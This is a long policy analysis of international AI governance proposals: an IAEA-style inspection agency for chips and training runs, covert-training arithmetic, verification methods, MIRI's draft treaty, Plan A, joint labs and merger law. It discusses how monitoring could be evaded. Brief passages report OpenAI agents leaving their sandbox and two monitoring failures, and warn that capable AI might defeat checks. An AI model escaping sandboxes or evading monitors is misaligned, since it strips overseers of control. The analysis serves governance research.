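The October entry rests on secondhand accounts of a few remarks, so it deserves less weight than the published documents. If they are accurate, Altman privately favoured a considerably stronger agency than the one OpenAI had just proposed in public. The two versions could be stages of one plan, as in 2023, when he expected voluntary steps to come first. They could also reflect different audiences, since OpenAI needs Washington's support for anything it publishes, but Altman did not need it to talk to his employees.

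In the talk, Altman also presented the agency as one of three competing paths. In the 2023 essay, a joint project and an inspection agency had been parts of one approach. By October 2026, merging the labs was a rival path, and he had added a third in which one company wins outright. Judged alone, an agency that needs both Washington and Beijing looks close to hopeless. It looks better to someone who believes the likely alternative is a single company controlling everyone's chips, but that belief needs its own argument, because the race could also continue.

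Altman's one-year deadline was new as well. In 2023 he had written that the world would need an agency "eventually", and in June 2026 that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation. The deadline is for OpenAI to choose what to push for, and governments could take much longer to build anything. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an undated OpenAI paper, promised that concrete policies for "pacing the frontier" would come soon, and on 30 November the company published a post about limiting how capable AI becomes.

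## How an agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect AI

Altman seems to have left open how far an agency's inspectors could go. Governments have argued over the same question for nuclear inspectors since they founded the IAEA. Their method is mostly bookkeeping. A state tells the agency what nuclear material it has, inspectors check, and other governments decide what to do if the figures are false. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out how much of this method would work for AI chips and training runs.

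### How nuclear inspections work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. A state first declares the material and the facilities that hold it, and sends an itemised inventory for each facility. The inventory lists the type, quantity, form and location of the material, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

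Inspectors then compare the inventory with what they find. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. As in a warehouse, the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the closing stock. If it doesn't, someone may have measured badly or taken material. Between visits, cameras record movements and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts an AI treaty based partly on this model, cites over 700 facilities under IAEA monitoring, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

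Small discrepancies are normal, so the agency judges them against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The agency's deadlines for detecting a loss depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to notice a missing significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

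Inspectors who check only declared material are unlikely to find a secret programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement for each state. A state that accepts it reports related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places there, often with a day's notice, and take swabs to detect traces of undeclared work.

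If a state can't explain what inspectors find, the agency's director general reports the matter to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can find the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The inspectors can't force their way into a building or confiscate anything.

### What happened in North Korea and Iran

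North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992 and declared about 90 grams of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had produced more. When the IAEA asked early in 1993 to inspect two undeclared waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions at the time. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the country's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had reported the discrepancy 13 years earlier, so enforcement failed much more than detection did.

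In Iran's case, the alarm came from an exiled opposition group, which revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, including the enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency's board found Iran in breach in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. Iran accepted unusually close inspection under a 2015 agreement that lifted many of these sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran cut back the inspectors' access from 2021. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer confirm where the country's highly enriched uranium was.

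Both cases suggest that inspectors can do their job only while the state they are inspecting finds cooperation worthwhile. In Iran's case, US government decisions also affected whether it found cooperation worthwhile.

### The same steps applied to AI

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives two reasons: compute can be measured, and only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work. An AI agency could therefore begin with a declaration of chips and the data centres that hold them, and add the large training runs that developers plan.

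| Step | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Material and facilities | Chips, data centres and large training runs |
| Count | Fuel rods, weights, laboratory samples | Serial numbers, electricity, operations used in training |
| Watch between visits | Cameras and seals | Cameras, power meters, recordings of network traffic |
| Look for secret work | Short-notice visits, swabs, intelligence | Short-notice visits, sales records, satellite images, whistleblowers |
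| Raise an alarm | A significant quantity is missing | Chips are missing, or a run exceeds its limit or fails a required test |
| Respond | Board of Governors, then Security Council | Depends on the treaty |

Krawec assessed how 24 of the IAEA's tools might apply to AI, without arguing for or against an AI version of the agency. A hardware inventory like the nuclear one would list a data centre's chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, and the inspecting body would keep it confidential. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, since nobody has the authority to demand it. A public database of news, patents, chip shipments and research papers would be much easier. The IAEA updates its nuclear database twice a day, and an independent group could build the AI version without asking any government or company.

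Counting chips doesn't show what anyone did with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits verification into four questions. Did the developer train and run its models as it declared? Do those models meet the agreed rules, for instance by passing a safety test? Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did? And is anyone hiding other data centres?

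Altman wants the agency to enforce safety standards, so his proposal depends heavily on the question about safety tests. Inspectors counting chips would not have discovered that OpenAI's agents were leaving their sandbox in July. They would have needed the test logs or their own access to the models. Even a perfect inspection only establishes that a developer followed the standards. As Baker and colleagues point out, someone still has to show that following them makes the system safe.

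### How long it takes to train a model in secret

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare every training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, and one developer secretly attempts a run of that size with 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume each achieves 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Together they do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

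| Chips | Time needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 70 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000 | Almost 8 years | 0.7 megawatts |

The power figures assume 700 watts per chip, the number Scher and colleagues give for an H100. They also estimate how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its buildings, heat and power lines, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

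A cheating developer therefore has to choose between a small site and a fast run. The run takes about 2.9 million chip-days regardless of the number of chips, so a smaller, less visible site has to stay secret for longer. With 10,000 chips, the run would take most of a year, giving inspectors time to find the site through a satellite image, an unusual electricity bill or an unhappy technician.

Inspectors would know where the large declared sites are, but a prohibited run there could finish in a month. If a state updated its chip register every 90 days, the developer could start and finish the run between two updates without moving any chips. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, which would be slightly too slow in this example. An agency would therefore need to watch the largest data centres more or less continuously.

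### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking that could each work largely independently. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A fourth relies on security features inside the chips, which could keep a protected record of the chips' work. The other two use equipment that inspectors attach from outside. Network taps record the data passing between chips, while sensors measure things like power use, so that inspectors can tell whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done.

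The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and lies carefully. The technical methods could later provide stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expected a determined state to get around the hardware until engineers had built much better versions and tested them by trying to break them.

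Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, in some cases with existing hardware. Other agreements would need major investment in equipment. They expect much more trouble verifying detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons, where no military would welcome foreign inspectors.

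These two assessments disagree less than they appear to. Harack and colleagues ask which agreements governments could verify if they paid for the necessary equipment, while Baker and colleagues also ask which checks would withstand a serious attempt to cheat using the equipment available in 2025. An agency could soon start registering chips, examining sales records and visiting data centres, but it couldn't yet prove remotely what a chip in another country had been computing.

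Several projects are trying to close that gap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute a training run used without exposing the model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps instead. The operator commits in advance to a record of what its machines did, so it can't change the record later. Inspectors then choose parts of it at random and check them in a room with no outside connection.

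Random checks can catch cheating even when inspectors repeat only a little of the work. If an operator has falsified 1 percent of the record, a single random check would probably miss it, but the chance that 300 checks would all miss it is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. To avoid detection, the operator would have to limit its cheating to a very small share of the work, which makes it hard to train anything large.

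*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors would learn too little to stop covert development if they measured only total computing operations, or the split between training a model and running it. A developer could stay within limits on both and still train a model the treaty forbids.

To find hidden data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory, because searching for the sites directly looks difficult. It also warns that very capable AI might defeat the checks. The two monitoring failures at OpenAI in October 2026 made this worry more concrete. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. The US could begin this work without a treaty, but other countries would have little reason to trust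 the results.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed legal text is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. The draft relies on an agreement between governments, led by the United States and China, unlike the plan that Altman named after Yudkowsky.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a hundredth of the run in the example above, and lower than the compute used for several leading models in 2025. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it, but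 nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. (OpenAI's November proposal tries another measure, how well a model predicts text.)

States would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and list its chips. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The 16-chip threshold comes from the limits on training. At the somewhat faster speeds the paper assumes, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and 10,000 would take little more than a day. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have anything to declare.

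Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. In this respect AI looks easier to control than most technologies, because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

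At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and limits on the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, because many chips must constantly exchange updates. With slow connections, a data centre could still answer users' questions but could hardly train a large new system. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

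This goes far beyond the IAEA's role, which doesn't include deciding whether a country may build a reactor. MIRI's inspectors could refuse a training run in advance, and the treaty would ban some AI research altogether. MIRI accepts that the political will for this doesn't exist, and proposes to begin with voluntary disclosures and a secure line between Washington and Beijing.

The MIRI draft's surprise inspections have a weak point. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had agreed by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues partly model this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes against it. The draft relies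 instead on each country's spies, and on the suspicion a veto would raise on the other side. This offers some protection, but the two countries most able to build superintelligence would still have the strongest right to refuse an inspection.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a long scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes that governments let AI development continue under joint supervision. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China slow development enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

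In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan's text, describes an inspection scheme in which the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They then move nearly all the chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can enter. Companies keep training models there, below a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to a list of further work for *Plan A*, engineers have begun some of the changes needed to restrict existing data centres to running finished models, but much remains to be done.

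Rodriguez and Cox say that under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no single world regulator. They put the initial cost of the verification hardware at less than $10 billion. The hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, so money would not be the main obstacle.

By the project's estimate, governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent could still be a lot of computing power. A country with 10 million chips could hide 150,000, enough to finish the training run in the earlier example in about 19 days. Scher and colleagues also say that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total.

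Alexander's answer is that a hidden project would have far less compute than the open ones. The AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to set off runaway self-improvement and gain a decisive advantage. Plan A only has to prevent a secret project from overtaking everyone else, so it can tolerate some cheating that MIRI's ban could not. Much depends on that calculation, though, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions.

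*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects responses from other researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought the plan was unlikely to happen but believed that even a partial version with good verification and transparency would help a lot. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that it would work as written, because people using AI to solve alignment would probably reach wrong answers and carry on. Better inspectors wouldn't resolve his objection, which is about what governments do with the extra time.

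### Objections to the nuclear comparison

No inspector could keep an inventory of models the way the IAEA does with fuel rods. Plutonium is difficult to make and leaves traces, while a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Defenders of chip controls reply that training a frontier model still takes a great deal of hardware, which inspectors can count. The MIRI draft accepts that nobody can recall models already available for download and instead limits how much further training people can give them. Plan A would restrict its data centres' network connections so tightly that copying a model out over them would take decades.

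This reply is good until the dangerous model exists. After that, an agency would also have to monitor what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. In 2025 they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence. If OpenAI automates its research on schedule, an agency that took several years to set up would probably have to monitor use from its first day.

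The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, by two thirds a year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a developer would need 1/81 of the original compute after four years, so the run that took 100,000 chips 29 days would take 1,000 chips about 36 days. Governments might not find a site that small. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall this quickly, so nuclear inspectors don't have the same problem.

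MIRI proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues say only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, and would have inspectors interview some of them and monitor where they work. Plan A would slow this research less and try to use the time before the controls fail. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project argued that this was not enough, since researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm that runs on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, answered that stopping researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. If the estimate holds, chip controls will work for only a limited number of years, and extending that period would mean policing what scientists can work on and say.

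If dangerous systems took less computing power to train, the rules would also cover smaller users. For now, the direct cost to them is modest. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's controls might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, a 3 percent increase would cancel out about a month of falling prices. But if ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous systems, even Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those computers.

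AI companies have more commercial secrets to protect than most nuclear plant operators. A rival could save months of work by learning how a lab prepares its data or trains its models, and some of those methods are short enough for an inspector to memorize. The IAEA has a duty to protect commercial secrets, and an AI agency could copy its rules. MIRI proposes forbidding inspectors to take away data or storage devices. Doing the checks in isolated rooms would reduce the risk further, although someone would still have to trust the machines there.

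Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and makes most research public, which leaves fewer secrets to steal. Mowshowitz says Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, liked this part of the plan. Every leading lab, including OpenAI, would give up a good deal under it, and the companies furthest ahead would lose the most.

The IAEA's inability to compel a state is a harder problem. Defenders say that inspectors only need to expose cheating early enough for governments to respond, as they did in North Korea. Governments could also cut off the supply of advanced chips to a country that stays outside the agreement, a form of pressure they lack in the nuclear case. For serious violations, the MIRI draft would let members move from sanctions to disrupting the project. Mowshowitz lists "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke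 down, among the main elements of Plan A. These measures might deter a small country, but they could start a war if used against the United States or China.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to begin with the countries on which the IAEA places the fewest demands. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because two powerful rivals inspected each other. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Its successor, New START, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine.

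## Merging the leading labs

The Demis plan would end the rivalry between the labs, which would either merge or work through one institution that supplies models to cooperating countries. By contrast, an inspection agency would monitor the labs while they continued to race.

In a full merger, one organisation would own the models, chips and contracts, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would no longer compete. If they instead formed a shared institution, the companies could survive and sell products built on the same underlying models. The public accounts don't show which arrangement Altman had in mind, who would own the new body or what a country would have to do to count as cooperating. 虎嗅网 stresses that he was describing a possibility, and that neither Google nor Anthropic had agreed to merge.

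### What Hassabis has said about a CERN for AI

Hassabis's early hopes were closer than his recent statements to Altman's version. He wanted to manage the risks of powerful AI by putting the best developers on a single team, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*. People sometimes likened the idea to the Manhattan Project. The reviewer thinks Hassabis's plan failed because of the egos that AI attracts. Elon Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before.

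In October 2023, Hassabis told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", and perhaps one day a body like the IAEA to audit AI systems. Under this proposal, the shared laboratory would research safety while companies kept building models. Hassabis saw the laboratory and the inspectors as parts of one system, whereas Altman presented them to his staff as alternatives.

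By 2025 Hassabis was talking more about cooperation in the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the intellectual abilities people have. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, he said he was kept awake by the need for countries, companies and researchers to cooperate during "the final steps of AGI". At a London festival that June, he said again that countries needed to cooperate but admitted how hard it would be, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

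Hassabis raised the CERN idea again in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if every other AI company joined, and he answered, "I think so." He said he had always dreamed of "an international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best minds would take the final steps together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright thought it was easy for Hassabis to say he would support a pause, since nobody expects all the competitors to agree. Hassabis more or less conceded this, adding that a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees".

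Altman's version goes further because it includes the companies and their products. At Davos, Hassabis described scientists working together on the final stage of research. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't mention merging Google DeepMind with its competitors or supplying models to some countries and withholding them from others. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that by July he was promoting a US standards body that would test models from companies that stayed separate. The Wire's *The people who are building AI don't know what they are doing*, another review of Mallaby's book, counts his CERN-like body among failed governance experiments.

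Accounts of the talk describe Hassabis's job differently; 龙's description is right, and The News International's is out of date. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

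Hassabis wrote that the change would let him "focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come", as quoted in eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). He may now have more time to argue for a CERN for AI, but he has less control over the lab that would have to join it. Google DeepMind is also part of a much larger company, so to merge it with OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet would have to either separate it from the rest of Google or take over the other two labs.

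### How CERN works

CERN, near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 European member states and had 25 by mid-2025. Each state has one vote on the CERN Council, which approves the budget and appoints the director-general. Together the states contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to their national income, so Germany pays about a fifth. In late 2025 OpenAI was planning $1.4 trillion of computing, enough money to fund CERN for several centuries.

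Much of the money goes on machines that no member would have paid for alone. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that smashes protons together. CERN runs the collider, while large international teams, mostly from universities, build the detectors and analyse the results. Two of these teams, ATLAS and CMS, share the collider but compete with each other. In July 2012 both announced that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson. Physicists trusted the discovery partly because the two teams had made it separately, using different detectors.

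A particle collider is much easier to share than an AI model because nobody can sell its discoveries, such as the Higgs boson. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available. Its staff also invented the World Wide Web, which had enormous commercial value, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. A merged AI lab could hardly follow these rules. Companies and armed forces would both want its models, and publishing a dangerous one would make it available to everyone. Someone would have to set prices, decide when a model was ready and choose who could have it. It would also be hard to persuade Washington to accept one vote per country, since American companies own all three labs.

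Intelsat, which the United States set up in 1964 with a group of mostly allied countries to run international communications satellites, is a better precedent for a shared product. Members invested roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites, and their votes depended on their investment. The United States began with a 61 percent share. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggested Intelsat in 2025 as a model for governing AGI. Washington would accept this model more readily than CERN's rules, because the largest investor would keep the most control. Smaller members would get the service and a share of the returns. But the Soviet Union never joined Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies.

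### Designs for a joint AI project

Researchers use the phrase "CERN for AI" for projects that have little in common. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that label. Some of these would create a public competitor to the commercial labs, others would create an institute that tests models, and only some would build frontier models jointly. Brundage thinks that much depends on whether a project would replace other AI development or run alongside it, and on how anyone would make money from the results. He wasn't sure he wanted to keep using the term because the possible outcomes vary so much.

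The design closest to a complete merger is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other development. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes it as a single secure facility that would take AGI development away from private firms. Companies could still build narrow AI, such as tools for reading medical scans. Member states would fund the consortium together and share the benefits. Its designers chose not to address whether governments would agree to the ban.

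In 2023, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several institutions considered a much smaller joint effort, which they called an AI Safety Project. It would give safety researchers from many countries the computing power and access to advanced models that they usually lack, and leave model-building to the companies. Ho and colleagues noted that developers might refuse access for security reasons, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the labs that most need them.

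*Building CERN for AI*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European version. The new institution would study how to make AI reliable and understandable, scale up the promising methods into cutting-edge systems, develop applications and work on hardware. It would have its own staff, and its programme directors would also fund outside teams, as the US defence research agency DARPA does. CFG's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, calls for participating governments and businesses to share the benefits.

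| Design | Could other labs build frontier AI? | How it would improve safety | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No, by international ban | One secure developer with no competitors | Member states |
| AI Safety Project | Yes | Shared research with access to companies' models | An international body |
| CFG's European institution | Yes | Research on reliable systems, built in public hands | European governments with partners |
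| Intelsat model | Depends on the agreement | A joint project under less pressure to race | Members, with votes weighted by investment |
| Demis plan, as reported | Not specified | The main labs stop racing each other | Not specified |

These designs have different security problems. MAGIC would have only one site to guard, but a thief could take the most advanced AI in the world from it. CFG's network of outside teams would let more researchers contribute, but more of them would need access to material worth stealing. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that a CERN-like body would need its own data centres and staff to manage relations with governments and commercial labs. Getting that infrastructure would take years unless the labs handed theirs over, which is an argument for a merger.

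*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new public lab is politically realistic but, without a pause, would start two or three generations behind and probably do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would do much more, and the essay's author would support it but doesn't expect it to happen. The essay argues that creating an institution is far easier than merging existing ones, and that even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would resist joining such a project.

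MAGIC would also depend on the inspectors from Altman's first path. A ban on other developers would have little effect unless someone could find their data centres, so governments would need chip registers and power meters as well as the joint laboratory. A less ambitious merger would not need the ban, but without it the merged lab would have competitors.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI committed itself to something like a merger. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The parties would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

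The promise is unusual, since few companies tell investors in advance that they might help a competitor win. But it let OpenAI judge for itself whether another project shared its values, and OpenAI could always conclude that it was still ahead, as each lab is likely to do in a close race. The charter also did not specify whether assisting meant lending a few researchers or handing over every data centre. To make such a promise dependable, the labs would need to name an outside judge and agree on what would trigger the promise before any of them knew who would be ahead.

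The joint government project that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in 2023 would avoid one of the charter's problems, because no lab would have to surrender to a competitor. But their essay did not explain who would own the project or what would happen to labs that refused to join.

Six months later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days, it had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined both, according to a Reuters report that 新智元 recounts. He had been OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues over disagreements about how to develop AI safely.

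Sutskever, who was on the board, remembered it a little differently when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in 2025. He described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which he had been very unhappy about. He did not know which side approached the other first. He said the talks ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

The attempt came when OpenAI was in crisis, so its failure isn't strong evidence about how a merger that both companies had planned for months would go. The crisis does show how much a merger would depend on the staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. A merged lab could keep all of both companies' models and chips and still lose the people who knew how to build the next model. Relations between the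 two chief executives had not obviously improved by February 2026. At a summit in India that month, most of the business leaders on stage joined hands, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, each raised a fist instead.

### What a merger would do to the race

A merger would remove the main reason the labs give for hurrying, because OpenAI could no longer lose customers to Anthropic or Google while it tested a model. 虎嗅网 adds that merging could cut duplicated spending and leave more resources for safety research.

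The same savings could also speed up AI development. If three labs have 100,000 chips each, each lab can do the large training run described in the discussion of inspections in about 29 days, and the result is three similar models. Together they could finish one such run in about 10 days if the work divided perfectly, or use the full 29 days on a run three times as large. A merged lab could therefore reach superintelligence sooner than any of the three would have alone. Whether it slowed down would depend on its managers and whoever supervised them, so a merger without a rule about pace could make things worse.

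Outside competitors would limit how long the merged lab could wait. eNCA lists Microsoft and Meta among Google's other rivals, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. If the closest of these were a year behind, the merged lab could spend up to a year on extra safety work before losing its lead, which could be extremely valuable. But the outsiders would keep working, and the merger might frighten some of them into trying harder.

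Governments faced a version of this problem in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Under the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union objected to the American monopoly in the meantime and to losing its veto over punishments for violations. It tested its own bomb in 1949. China could raise similar objections to a joint AI body that started with American labs and chips, even if it was offered membership later.

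A merger would also concentrate power. 新智元 points out that one institution would decide when to release the strongest models, which countries received them and when to stop. It argues that the result would be much the same as on the path Altman called terrible, with only one organisation able to build the best AI. Joining voluntarily would matter a good deal to the companies, but everyone else would depend on a single supplier either way. A country in a dispute with the institution could lose access to technology its hospitals and army had come to rely on. Altman himself worried in August about AI ending up in too few hands (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*).

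Supporters could answer that many governments might share control, which would be better than leaving it with three companies. That depends almost entirely on the voting rules, and Altman is not reported to have described any. 虎嗅网 doubts that OpenAI would accept a body led by Google, or that Google would accept one led by OpenAI, and expects the struggle for power to move from the market into the merged body. Managers competing for computing time there might then rush their projects much as companies do.

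The labs would also lose an independent check on one another. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, somewhat as the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN can check each other's physics. If a merged lab adopted a flawed safety method, all its members' frontier models would share the flaw. The lab could guard against this by keeping two separate teams. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a network of publicly funded nonprofit labs in several countries, partly to avoid a single point of failure. His network would preserve more independence than a merger, but it would require much closer coordination than the labs have now.

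### US merger law

American competition law would make it very hard for the leading labs to merge. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers under their Merger Guidelines of December 2023, and the FTC's chairman under President Trump said in February 2025 that they would stay in force.

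Under the guidelines, the agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, while a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

Suppose three labs have 30 percent of the market each and a fourth company has the rest. Before merging, the three contribute 3 × 30<sup>2</sup> = 2,700 points to the index. Afterwards, the combined company contributes 90<sup>2</sup> = 8,100, so the index rises by 5,400 points, 54 times the threshold. The agencies' looser 2010 guidelines presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it raised the index by more than 200 points to a score above 2,500, so a return to those figures wouldn't help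 the labs.

The companies' lawyers would probably argue that the market is much wider. If it included smaller developers and models that anyone can download, each of the three labs might have only a tenth of it.

| | Three labs with 30% each, one rival with 10% | Three labs with 10% each, seven rivals with 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Index before | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| Index after | 8,200 | 1,600 |
| Rise | 5,400 | 600 |
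| Presumed harmful? | Yes | No |

In the wider market the final score stays below 1,800, so the presumption doesn't apply, although the agencies could still oppose the merger on other evidence. The shares are invented, and a court would have to decide which products compete. But the labs would find the wider market awkward to defend, because they would be telling a judge that they had plenty of competitors while merging because they believed only a few companies could build the most dangerous systems.

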